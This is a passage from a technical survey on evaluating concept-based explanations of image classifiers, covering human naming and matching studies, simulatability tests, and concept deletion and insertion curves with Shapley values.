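Asking other people to judge the names can avoid the synonym problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a two-phase study of 100 concepts from a language model. In the first phase, nine annotators saw only the words associated with a concept and wrote a name for it, producing 303 names averaging 4.1 words. In the second, annotators rated how well candidate names fitted the same words, without knowing where each name came from. The candidates were names from the first phase, the developers' own labels, and wrong names included as distractors. Annotators clearly distinguished the real labels from the distractors, so they evidently understood the task. The developers' label beat a human-written name with a probability of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66).

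Under this design, "car tyre" and "wheel of a vehicle" count as equally good names, but a vague name such as "things" also fits a lot of evidence. Vague names will score too well unless the distractors include names of closely related concepts.

*Concept Retrieval* (2025) studies image search, but its test, which combines naming and matching, would also work for explanations of a classifier. Participants see a set of images, rate how much they share a concept, and describe it in one to four words. They then see another image and decide whether it contains the concept they named fully, partially or not at all. This image is either the one the search started from, a random one, or one with the same objects in a different arrangement. People should find no match in the random image and a partial match in the rearranged one. A vague description will tend to match every image, so a match with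 a random image is a sign that the description is vague.

Some researchers collect ratings on a large scale. *CFM* (2026) used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, to answer 1,000 questions about the consistency of a vision model's concepts and 1,000 about the quality of the concepts' names. The researchers kept the answers of 152 participants in the first task and 107 in the second. They removed people from the naming task who had answered "NA" to almost every question. This filters out workers who answered carelessly, but it would also filter out anyone who found most of the concepts impossible to name.

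### Matching a region to one of five concepts

In the most detailed matching study so far, Grobrügge and colleagues compared their method HU-MCD with ACE and MCD, using a task adapted from Zhang and colleagues. Participants saw a test image with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each shown through typical examples. They picked the concept to which the region belonged. If they were unsure, they could choose up to three concepts, or none. They also marked which concepts they found recognisable and described each of those in one or two words.

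*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* includes a similar task in which users choose an image that may belong to a concept. The wrong options come from other concepts that the same method found. A photograph usually contains several concepts, so a "wrong" image may well show the right one somewhere. Highlighting the region makes it much clearer what the participant should match.

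Grobrügge and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes, including zebra, ox and police van. For each class and method, they prepared ten questions, each using five concepts drawn at random from the ten most influential, for a total of 300 questions. They recruited participants through Prolific and paid them £3 for about half an hour, plus 3 pence for each correct match. The 41 people in the final sample each answered 15 questions, one per method for each of five classes. Each method's accuracy is therefore based on 205 answers, and its share of recognisable concepts on 1,025 ratings.

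| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Recognisable concepts | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable concepts with a unique description | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Similarity of descriptions within a concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions between concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The accuracies correspond to 144 correct answers for HU-MCD, 88 for ACE and 64 for MCD. HU-MCD leads ACE by 27 points, with a standard error of about 5 points, which is far more than chance would plausibly produce. ACE's 12-point lead over MCD is less certain (p = 0.029).

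To compare descriptions without deciding what counts as a synonym, Grobrügge and colleagues turned each one into a vector with GloVe, a table of word vectors learned from large amounts of text, in which words with similar uses get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

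which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Let $v_{c,i}$ be the vector of participant $i$'s description of concept $c$, and $n_c$ the number of descriptions of that concept. The similarity within concept $c$ is the average over all pairs of participants who described it,

$$W_c = \frac{2}{n_c(n_c-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(v_{c,i}, v_{c,j}),$$

and the similarity between concepts $c$ and $d$ of the same class is the average over all pairs of descriptions with one from each,

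$$B_{c,d} = \frac{1}{n_c n_d} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \cos(v_{c,i}, v_{d,j}).$$

Good concepts have a high $W$ and a low $B$. The paper calls these "inner-concept" and "intra-concept" similarity, although the second compares different concepts within one class. Neither number means much alone, because even unrelated words have some similarity in GloVe. The difference $W - B$ is 0.21 for HU-MCD, 0.10 for ACE and 0.03 for MCD. Two people describing the same MCD concept therefore use hardly more similar wording than two people describing different ones.

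People found slightly more of MCD's concepts recognisable than ACE's, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.38). But they matched MCD's regions less often. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts within a class look much alike, so people can recognise each of them and still not know which one a region belongs to. A naming test would not have revealed this problem without comparing the concepts. When the researchers counted only concepts that a participant had described differently from the others, the share found recognisable fell by 12 points for MCD, 8 for ACE and 6 for HU-MCD.

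The similarities have a weakness in that participants described only the concepts they had marked as recognisable, so the concepts they couldn't recognise hardly affect them. For ACE, this leaves fewer than half of the ratings, or about five descriptions per concept if each class supplied ten.

### How ACE can score 99% and 43%

In Ghorbani and colleagues' intruder test, people were right about ACE's concepts 99% of the time, but accuracy dropped to 43% in the other test. The two tests have similar chance rates (16.7% and 20%), so the difference in chance rates can't explain the drop.

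The most important difference is probably where the wrong options come from. Ghorbani and colleagues' intruder was "conceptually different" from the other five images. In the matching task, all the wrong options are among the most influential concepts for the same class. A chair leg among five pieces of calm sea is easy to spot, but a new piece of sea could belong to any of ACE's three ocean concepts.

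In Fel and colleagues' intruder test of CRAFT, which used same-class intruders, 36 machine-learning experts were 70% accurate and 37 laypeople were 61% accurate. This was a different method with different images, but it suggests that same-class options alone can lower accuracy by about 30 points.

The matching task also gives the judge less evidence per question. The judge sees a single region, which may be small or oddly cut, and must compare it with five groups. In the intruder test, the judge can compare five genuine examples with one another and only has to notice which piece does not fit.

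Finally, the method's own mistakes can lower the matching score. ACE's intruder questions came from concepts after it had removed outlying segments, but a matching question requires the method to assign a region of a new image to one of its concepts. If it assigns a piece of bumper to the wheel concept, a participant who answers "bumper" is marked wrong. The 43% therefore reflects both how well people understand ACE's concepts and how well ACE applies them to new images. Both matter to users, because an explanation of a new photograph also depends on the assignment.

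The two scores are therefore compatible. The segments within each ACE concept look alike, but the concepts are often hard to tell apart or to find again.

### The study's own choices

Grobrügge and colleagues excluded participants whose accuracy was below 20%, the score they expected from guessing. Excluding people based on the outcome being measured raises the averages. The rule also keeps most guessers, since someone who guesses on all 15 questions has a 60% chance of getting at least three right, and the guessers who stay in average 27%. MCD's 31% may therefore be closer to guessing than it looks. Since every participant saw all three methods, the rule doesn't obviously favour any of them. Failing the study's attention checks is a safer reason for exclusion because the checks don't depend on the concepts.

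The effect of letting participants choose up to three concepts is harder to assess, because the paper does not state how such answers were scored. If an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right concept, a participant who always picked three at random would be right 60% of the time and would earn more. The low scores of ACE and MCD suggest that people rarely did this or that it did not increase their earnings. Partial credit is unlikely, since all three accuracies correspond to whole numbers out of 205. But if one method's concepts led people to choose several options more often, the scoring rule would affect the ranking.

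The researchers were also testing their own method, MCD. For fairness, they made it return at least five concepts per class so that there would be enough options. But if MCD would otherwise have found fewer, some of the extra concepts may be near-duplicates, which lower scores on this task.

HU-MCD's advantage may come more from its segments than from its concepts. Segment Anything, which cuts out its regions, learned from outlines people had drawn, and Grobrügge and colleagues themselves credit it for how distinct the concepts are. ACE shows ragged patches, and MCD shows blocky areas that don't follow the edges of objects. Running ACE's clustering on Segment Anything's regions would separate the effect of the segments from that of the concepts. Clean outlines make an explanation easier to read but don't affect what the classifier computes.

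### ConEx repeats the measures

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, used the same task and measures with 58 participants. ConEx works in the opposite direction from ACE. A language model first proposes visual attributes for a class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. A text-prompted segmentation model then searches the images for these attributes, and ConEx keeps those that the model finds often enough and that cover enough of the object.

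| | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 72.13% | 58.47% | 34.32% |
| Recognisable concepts | 70.48% | 49.51% | 62.28% |
| Similarity of descriptions within a concept | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of descriptions between concepts | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

ACE and MCD rank in the same order as in the HU-MCD study on nearly every measure, but ACE's accuracy is 16 points higher than in that study, a difference of more than three standard errors. The two studies used different classes and different people, so their accuracies cannot be compared directly. ConEx's 72% therefore does not show that it is better than HU-MCD, which scored 70%, and Elisha and colleagues did not include HU-MCD in their comparison.

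A high naming score is also less impressive for ConEx than for ACE, because every ConEx concept begins as a phrase and we should expect people to be able to name it. The score doesn't measure whether the classifier represents a concept such as "floppy ears" at all. Elisha and colleagues also had participants rate ConEx's concept sets on a ten-point scale, with averages of 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for fit with the class. These ratings are hard to interpret because participants didn't rate any other method.

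The ConEx figures are weak support for any ranking of the methods until someone clears up the problems in the paper's statistics. Its p-values are almost the same as those in the HU-MCD study, although the scores are not. The gap in accuracy between ACE and MCD is 24 points in ConEx (p = 0.028) and 12 points in the HU-MCD study (p = 0.029), even though ConEx had more participants. A gap of 24 points with 290 answers per method is about six standard errors, so the p-value should be far smaller. The gap in recognisable concepts is nearly three times as large as in the HU-MCD study, but its p-value only falls from 0.38 to 0.35. Also, none of the three accuracies matches a whole number of correct answers out of 290. Partial credit or missing answers could explain that, but not the p-values.

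### Sub-concepts and the narrower group

Fel and colleagues used a different matching test to check whether CRAFT's sub-concepts improve on the concepts it splits. They showed participants a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and asked which of the two suited it better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76% of the time and laypeople 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

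This result was likely from the start. The crop comes from the sub-concept, which is the narrower group, so the sub-concept's other members will usually resemble the crop more than the wider group's members do. Almost any sensible way of splitting a group of images would pass this test. The intruder test is the fairer comparison, and the sub-concepts did only slightly better on it, with 75% against 70% for experts, which could be chance (p = 0.18), and 67% against 61% for laypeople (p = 0.043).

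### Predicting the network's output

People may be able to name and recognise every concept in an explanation and still learn nothing about the network. A more demanding test is whether the explanation helps them predict what the network will do, which researchers call *simulatability*. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured it with 1,150 participants across three scenarios. They tested heatmaps rather than concepts, and found that a method's usefulness varied widely between scenarios.

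Fel and colleagues applied the design to ACE and CRAFT. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's prediction and an explanation, and then predicted its output for seven new images without an explanation. The score, called utility, is

$$U = \frac{\text{average accuracy of people trained with explanations}}{\text{average accuracy of people trained without them}},$$

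so that anything above 1 means the explanations helped. The three scenarios were a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a classifier of leaves that differ in ways a layperson cannot see, and a classifier that confuses red foxes with kit foxes. The table gives the average accuracy over the three sessions, with the utility in brackets.

| | No explanation | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT with concept heatmaps |
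|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 71% (1.15) | 85% (1.38) | 94% (1.53) |
| Leaves | 75% | 79% (1.05) | 85% (1.12) | 86% (1.15) |
| Red and kit foxes | 60% | 47% (0.78) | 53% (0.88) | 52% (0.87) |

With CRAFT's concepts, people learned to predict the biased classifier almost perfectly. The best heatmap method reached a utility of 1.34 in that scenario. CRAFT's gain on the leaves was smaller, partly because people trained without explanations were already right 75% of the time, which caps the utility at 1.33. Utilities from different scenarios are therefore not on the same scale.

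In the fox scenario, no method beat the baseline, in which participants saw only images and predictions. Participants who saw ACE's or CRAFT's concepts did worse than the baseline and were about as accurate as if they had guessed between the two foxes. The explanations may have drawn attention to details that did not matter for the network's mistakes.

Prediction tests come closer to faithfulness than naming and matching do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that one can regard simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, with a person or a language model in place of an arbitrary predictor. But how well the predictor does depends on which inputs the experimenter chooses. Suppose a classifier recognises basketball by the court floor, and the explanation names the jerseys. Nearly every basketball photograph contains both, so people who look for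 jerseys will predict the classifier's output correctly for the wrong reason. Only photographs with jerseys but no court, or a court but no jerseys, would reveal the error.

### How many concepts people can use

A longer explanation may be more complete, but people have to keep track of more concepts. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports an experiment with 125 Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. They saw a photograph of a scene and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked those that were present. The software used their answers to add up scores for four possible classes, and participants chose the class they thought the network had predicted. Another group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

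| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Concepts in the image that people ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Network's output predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The concepts gave people almost no advantage over the example images. Each group had roughly 31 participants and individuals varied widely, so a lead of 3 to 5 points could easily be due to chance.

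The accuracy of around 64% is worse than it seems, because the researchers used only images for which ticking the concepts correctly leads to the network's actual prediction. A participant who ticked the concepts correctly in every image would have reached 100%, so the missing 36 points come from people who overlooked concepts or ticked absent ones. The concepts were ordinary labelled things rather than the output of a clustering algorithm, and there were only eight to check, but people still missed more than a quarter of those in the picture. Some of the errors in matching tests must therefore also come from people who understood the concept but failed to see it.

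Participants then saw a chart of how many predictions an explanation of each length gets right, and chose how many concepts they would like an explanation to have. Of these participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend staying below 32. Their data support short explanations more strongly than that exact limit, since recognition declines from 8 concepts onwards without a clear break and accuracy hardly changes. The researchers suspect that developers debugging a network would accept longer explanations than laypeople do.

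The limit applies to what one person has to read at a time. A sparse autoencoder with thousands of features can stay within it if only a few are active for each input. ACE starts with 25 clusters per class, which is near the limit, and Grobrügge and colleagues showed people five concepts per question.

### Language models as simulators

Recent prediction tests mostly concern text, and experimenters increasingly use language models in place of human participants. Sun and colleagues ran a prediction experiment with people in addition to their intruder test, and report that hard-to-understand concepts lowered people's trust. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, both people and language models predict a system's output before and after they see an explanation. The explanations are the system's own statements about its reasons rather than concepts, but the before-and-after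 design can be applied directly to concept-based explanations.

For concept-based explanations, Poché and colleagues introduced an automated version called ConSim in 2025, in which a language model receives the concepts and predicts the classifier's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) replicates and extends ConSim and warns that such simulators can bypass the explanations. For example, if the classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, a language model can label the reviews without using the explanation and still match the classifier most of the time. A person could do the same, which is why Colin and colleagues divide people's accuracy with explanations by their accuracy without them. This baseline is even more important for a simulator that may be better at the task than the classifier. It also helps to include plenty of inputs that the classifier gets wrong,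 because a simulator that just gives the correct label will fail to predict the classifier's output on them. Another useful check is to run the simulator with the explanation of a different classifier, since unchanged accuracy would show that it was not using the explanation.

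## Deleting and inserting concept regions in images

People can recognise a concept, name it and find it in new photographs whether or not the classifier uses it. In concept deletion, an experimenter removes concepts from photographs and records how many photographs the classifier still labels correctly. Concept insertion reverses this by starting with an empty image and revealing one concept at a time. Both tests require only editing pixels and recording the classifier's output, so they work for any image classifier.

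### The procedure

Ghorbani and colleagues ran both tests on ACE's concepts, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The steps are:

1. Divide each photograph into segments in the same way as for finding the concepts.
2. Pass each segment through the network and assign it to the concept whose examples have the most similar representations.
3. Rank the concepts by importance score.
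4. For deletion, cover every segment of the top concept with a fill, such as grey, and record the accuracy over all photographs. Then cover the second concept as well, and continue down the ranking. For insertion, start with nothing but fill and uncover the concepts in the same order.
5. Repeat step 4 with the concepts in random order and in reverse order.

The choice of fill can change the accuracy. The assignment in step 2 can also go wrong. If the software assigns half of the logos to the window concept, deleting the logo concept leaves them in the picture, and the logo looks unimportant. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, used a variant of deletion that could serve as a check. Their networks first score a list of named concepts and then compute the class from those scores. They drew boxes by hand around the parts of a photograph that show a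 concept, such as a bird's tail, set the pixels inside to zero and measured how far the concept's score fell. If the score barely falls, the region is probably not what the network uses to score the concept, and the change in accuracy from deleting it is weak evidence about the concept's importance.

Step 2 also assigns every segment to a concept, even a patch of sky that fits none of them. MCD and HU-MCD set aside segments that match every concept less closely than they match the part of the representation that the concepts don't cover. Vielhaben et al. and Grobrügge et al. leave these segments out of the deletions.

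### From smallest sets to curves

Let $C$ be the set of concepts in a photograph. Let $v(S)$ equal 1 if the classifier gives the right class when only the concepts in $S$ are visible, and 0 otherwise. The smallest sufficient concepts (SSC) are the smallest set $S$ with $v(S) = 1$. The smallest destroying concepts (SDC) are the smallest set $S$ with $v(C \setminus S) = 0$, where $C \setminus S$ means all the concepts except those in $S$.

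Finding these sets exactly takes a lot of computation because 25 concepts have about 34 million combinations. A curve tests only 26 of them (no concepts, the top one, the top two and so on), so it can overestimate the size of the smallest set. If a useless concept ranks first and the second concept alone is sufficient, the insertion curve doesn't rise until two concepts are inserted. A curve can therefore change slowly because good concepts were ranked poorly. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) searches for minimal sets directly, though it erases concepts from the network's representation rather than from the image. According to the paper, scores for single concepts cannot show when several concepts are necessary or sufficient together.

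Researchers often reduce a curve to the area under it. If $A_j$ is the accuracy after $j$ of $m$ concepts, the area, scaled so that it equals the curve's mean height, is

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{A_{j-1} + A_j}{2} .$$

A good ranking gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

Accuracy changes only when a different class has the highest probability. If deleting the logo lowers the probability of "police van" from 0.99 to 0.55, the accuracy stays the same. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures the area under the curve of the predicted probability. Some photographs start with a much higher probability than others, which makes an average hard to interpret. In a test on images of mineral grains, *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) divides each probability by its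 starting value. Each curve has 21 points, and the score is the area above it, so a higher score means that the deletions lowered the probability more. The test covers only 30 grains, five from each of six categories.

The area can also hide where two curves differ. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compares its pixel rankings with those of a simpler method, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect. The simpler method's curves are steeper until about 20% of the pixels have changed, and the new method does better after that. The new method scores better on area in both tests, but the simpler method would better serve someone who only looks at the few most important regions.

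### An invented example

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of a set of police van photographs, and an explanation ranks three concepts in the order logo, wheel, asphalt. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Order of deletion | Nothing removed | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Mean height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo, wheel, asphalt | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
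| Asphalt, wheel, logo | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Both curves start and end at the same height because they remove the same three concepts. The gap of 0.26 therefore comes entirely from the order, and it shows that the ranking puts the more damaging deletions first. The final accuracy is a better guide than the gap to whether the explanation is complete. If the classifier also relied on a light bar that the explanation had missed, both curves would end higher, but there could still be a gap between them. Here the final accuracy is 0.15, so the classifier can do little without these three concepts.

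Comparing a ranking with its reverse roughly doubles its apparent advantage over chance, because a ranking that is slightly better than chance becomes slightly worse than chance when reversed. If removing only the wheel leaves an accuracy of 0.75, and removing the logo and the asphalt leaves 0.55, the mean height over all six possible orders is 0.58, so the explanation's ranking beats chance by 0.14. With only three concepts, a random ranking would also put them in the best order one time in six, so the result needs to hold over many classes before it is strong evidence.

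### ACE's result

In Ghorbani and colleagues' test, removing the five most important concepts caused the classifier to misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. Adding the same five concepts to an empty image brought accuracy to "within 80% of the original accuracy".

The second figure could mean two things. If the original accuracy was 80%, the five concepts may have restored accuracy to at least 64%, which is four fifths of the original. Taken literally, "within 80%" means that accuracy fell short of the original by at most four fifths, so it was at least 16%. Ghorbani and colleagues probably meant the first, since they present the result as a success.

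*Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the tests with ACE on 20 ImageNet classes, using the same classifier, Inception-V3. Accuracy was 48.57% with the top five concepts added and 17.88% with them removed. The paper doesn't give the accuracy on unedited photographs for these classes, but in a smaller test on five classes, accuracy was still about 85% after removing the least important concepts. If the 20 classes started at a similar level, adding the top five concepts restored nearly 60% of the original accuracy, and removing them reduced it by nearly 80%.

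The deletion result therefore roughly agrees with that of Ghorbani and colleagues, while the insertion result lies between the two readings. The repetition used different classes, 20 clusters instead of 25 and a different layer of the network, but it still suggests that ACE's top five concepts are closer to being necessary together than to being sufficient.

### Concepts that stand in for each other

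In the invented example, removing the logo first lowers the classifier's score by 0.30, while removing it last lowers the score by 0.55. The drop is smaller when the logo is removed first because the wheel is still visible and partly makes up for the missing logo. This effect is strongest in a classifier that needs only one of the two concepts. A deletion curve then attributes the whole drop in score to the concept removed second, and an insertion curve attributes the whole rise to the concept added first.

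The same thing happens with pixels when a photograph contains several copies of an object. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) notes that sensitivity-based methods highlight every visible copy, because each one influences the output, while a method that looks for a sufficient set of pixels can leave some copies out. Concept deletion avoids this problem for two wheels on the same van, since it covers all the wheels at once. The problem remains for a wheel and a logo, or for near-duplicates such as ACE's three ocean surfaces when they appear together.

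Shapley values divide the credit without depending on one order. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To get a concept's value, one reveals the concepts in every possible order, notes how much the output rises when this concept appears, and takes the average. For a concept $i$ among $m$ concepts, this is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right],$$

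where $|S|$ is the number of concepts in $S$, and $v(S)$ can now be any output, such as the accuracy when only $S$ is visible. The values of all the concepts add up to the difference between the complete image and the empty one. A concept that never changes the output gets zero, and two concepts that always have the same effect get equal values.

If the logo or the wheel alone is enough, whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each has a value of ½. In the invented example with three concepts, the values are 0.43 for the logo, 0.28 for the wheel and 0.04 for the asphalt. They add up to 0.75, the difference between 0.90 and 0.15.

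Shapley values do not reveal why two concepts share the credit. A classifier that needs both the logo and the wheel produces the same values as one that needs either:

| The classifier needs | Deleting one concept | Inserting one concept | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo or wheel | No effect | Restores the prediction | ½ |
| Logo and wheel | Destroys the prediction | No effect | ½ |

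So the experimenter still needs both deletion and insertion to find out which kind of classifier they are testing. A concept's value also falls when other concepts can substitute for it. If any one of five concepts is enough, each gets a value of only ⅕, so a method that splits one concept into several near-duplicates can lower the rank of all of them.

### Approximating Shapley values

Exact Shapley values require the output for every combination of concepts, so researchers approximate them. CONE-SHAP, a method by Li and colleagues, divides each photograph into more than a hundred segments. It assumes that a segment interacts only with segments that touch it or belong to the same concept, and it samples five of these neighbours at a time. A concept's score is the average of its segments' scores.

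Li and colleagues compared this score with ACE's ranking and with plain occlusion, which deletes one segment at a time and records how far the class score falls. The table shows the classifier's accuracy.

| Ranking | Top concept removed | Top five removed | Top concept added | Top five added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 60.97% | 17.88% | 11.63% | 48.57% |
| Occlusion | 34.58% | 8.38% | 44.40% | 61.36% |
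| CONE-SHAP | 34.15% | 4.73% | 46.56% | 67.78% |

Most of the improvement over ACE comes from occlusion, and accounting for interactions adds a few more points. Both scores have an advantage in this test because they rank concepts by the damage done by deleting their segments, which is also what the test measures. ACE's TCAV score measures the effect of a tiny step in the representation, so it could easily have failed to predict the effect of a deletion. The table therefore shows that TCAV poorly predicts what happens when a concept is removed from the image, but it is weaker evidence that CONE-SHAP identifies what the classifier relies on.

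Sun, Ma and colleagues instead use Segment Anything to divide a photograph into segments, then train a small surrogate network for that photograph alone. The surrogate's input is a list of zeros and ones that records which segments are visible, and its last layer is a copy of the classifier's. They estimate the Shapley values from 50,000 samples of the surrogate, which takes about four minutes per image, compared with more than 24 hours for the same calculation with the classifier itself. Without the copied layer, the area under the insertion curve fell from 81.8% to 50.4% on ImageNet.

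The segments are not concepts in the sense used here, because the method doesn't link a wheel in one photograph to wheels in others. But the same shortcut would work for concepts, with a single 0 or 1 representing all the wheels in the picture.

### Large regions do more damage

Covering half of a photograph usually harms a classifier's prediction more than covering a twentieth of it, whatever the two regions show. ACE's segments cover about 7% of the image on average at the coarsest resolution and just over 1% at the finest. A concept made of coarse segments may therefore seem important only because deleting it removes more of the image.

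Segment size could account for part of the difference between ACE and the other two rankings in Li and colleagues' comparison. Occlusion and CONE-SHAP tend to give large segments high scores, because deleting them changes the output more. TCAV is less sensitive to size, since ACE enlarges every segment to fill the input before it computes the representation. If occlusion put the largest concepts first, both of its curves would be steeper even if these concepts mattered no more per pixel. Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of concepts, so their results can't rule this out. In a separate measure of faithfulness, they divided the damage by the number of segments, but this doesn't correct for their size.

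Vielhaben and colleagues instead plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed. They call this essential for comparing methods whose segments differ in size. Deleting a larger region then makes a method look better only if accuracy falls faster per pixel removed.

A second remedy is to compare each deletion with random deletions of the same area. Suppose the logo covers 3% of the image and deleting it lowers accuracy by 30 points. If deleting random patches that add up to 3% lowers accuracy by only 2 points, the logo's size does not explain the drop. The patches should come from similar places in the image, because deleting a patch of sky usually affects accuracy much less than deleting another part of the van. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a related control, comparing the top concepts with an equal number of random ones. That works for concepts inside a network,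 which have no area, but in an image the same number of concepts can cover very different areas.

Even when accuracy is plotted against deleted area, Vielhaben and colleagues point out, a method could get the steepest curve by treating the whole object as one concept. For an image of a police van, the explanation would then show only that the classifier relies on the van. In their test on ten ImageNet classes, ICE and a version of MCD whose concepts had to be at right angles to one another came close to this. For both, accuracy fell after the first concept and then levelled off. Among the remaining methods, standard MCD had the steepest decline, ahead of ACE and a version of MCD that uses k-means clustering. A steep curve is therefore a good sign only if the decline continues over several concepts.

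Insertion scores may depend more on the size of the selected region than deletion scores do. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, tested explanations of video classifiers and argue that the area under the insertion curve favours methods that select more pixels. Their own method selects about a fifth as many pixels as the strongest competitor and had the best deletion scores in most of the tests, but competitors with larger selections did better on insertion. The argument helps excuse their method's lower insertion scores, but it is plausible because a larger selection also reveals more of the surroundings.

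The results of Sun, Ma and colleagues fit this pattern. On ImageNet, their method scored 83.4% on insertion, compared with 76.6% for the runner-up, LIME. On deletion, where lower is better, it scored 23.8%, only slightly better than DeepLIFT and LIME, which both scored 25.3%. The competing methods ranked SLIC segments, while theirs ranked regions from Segment Anything, so the large lead on insertion may be partly due to the size and shape of the regions.

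The small lead on deletion is also uncertain. The standard deviation over three runs was only 0.005 points, but it mainly reflects randomness in the sampling. The same method scored 12.5% on deletion in another of the ImageNet experiments. If the two experiments used different photographs, the choice of photographs can matter far more than the choice of method. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling the photographs.

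### HU-MCD against ACE and MCD

Grobrügge and colleagues tested HU-MCD with a ResNet50 classifier on 500 ImageNet validation photographs, 50 from each of ten classes. They plotted the classifier's accuracy against the share of pixels covered. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD on both deletion and insertion. Its lead over MCD was smaller on insertion, where the two were level at some points. ACE performed near-randomly on insertion.

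This is a much worse result for ACE than the 48.57% that Li and colleagues found after adding five concepts, but the tests differ. Grobrügge and colleagues used another classifier and other classes, and they only added or removed concepts that appear in at least 75% of the photographs. Without this rule, the later points on a curve would be averages over a few unusual photographs. But the rule also shortens the curve, and a method that finds many rarer concepts has fewer left to insert. Vielhaben and colleagues also shorten their curves, ending them at the number of concepts in the class with the fewest, and areas under curves that end at different points are not comparable.

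Grobrügge and colleagues suggest that ACE also did poorly because insertion begins with a completely covered image, so the first concepts appear on an input that looks nothing like a photograph. This makes insertion harder for every method, although HU-MCD and MCD performed better. With 500 photographs, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 2 percentage points, so large differences between the curves are unlikely to be due to chance. For a single class with 50 photographs, the standard error is 7 points, which is too large to tell whether HU-MCD explains zebras better than police vans.

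### One ranking per class or one per photograph

ACE's low scores are also partly due to how its concepts were ranked, which is separate from the quality of the concepts. In the tests by Grobrügge and colleagues and by Vielhaben and colleagues, MCD and HU-MCD ranked concepts separately for each photograph, by how much each concept contributed to that photograph's class score. ACE used the same order for every photograph of a class, because a TCAV score applies to the whole class.

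Suppose the logo ranks first for police vans, but one photograph shows a van from an angle that hides the logo. With a class-wide ranking, the first deletion removes nothing from this photograph, and the prediction stays correct. A ranking made for the photograph starts with something visible, such as the wheel, so it will usually produce a steeper curve, even with the same concepts and segments. Li and colleagues give a real example with three photographs of jeeps. The front window is the most important concept in the first, with a score of 0.49, but it isn't visible in the third, where the body matters most.

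TCAV also produces ties. Its score doesn't depend on the size of each effect, so every concept with a positive effect in all the photographs gets the maximum of 1.0, and the order among these concepts is arbitrary.

Testing each method with both class-wide and per-photograph rankings can separate the effect of the ranking from that of the concepts. MCD and HU-MCD already provide class-wide scores. Vielhaben and colleagues used the class-wide ranking for ACE because it has no score for single photographs, but the sensitivity used to calculate TCAV has a value for each photograph and could rank the concepts present in it. This ranking may be noisy, but the comparison would be fairer.

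The ranking to report depends on the claim. "The logo matters for police vans" is a claim about the class, so the test should use one order for all the photographs. The results should also include how often the logo is visible, because a concept that is decisive wherever it appears can still have little effect on the average if it is rarely visible. "The classifier recognised this van by its logo" is a claim about one photograph, so it needs a ranking made for that photograph.

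## Choosing what replaces a deleted region

An image has a value at every pixel, so an experimenter who deletes a concept has to put something in its place. If the experimenter covers the logo on a police van with flat grey, the classifier receives an image with a kind of patch that was absent from its training photographs. A fall in accuracy may then come from the missing logo or from the patch. The difference between edited test inputs and training inputs is called distribution shift.

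*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much the shift alone can reduce accuracy. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs edited this way, reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network could not use it. This also supports Grobrügge and colleagues' explanation for ACE's poor insertion curve, which starts from an image that is all fill.

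### When the outline reveals the class

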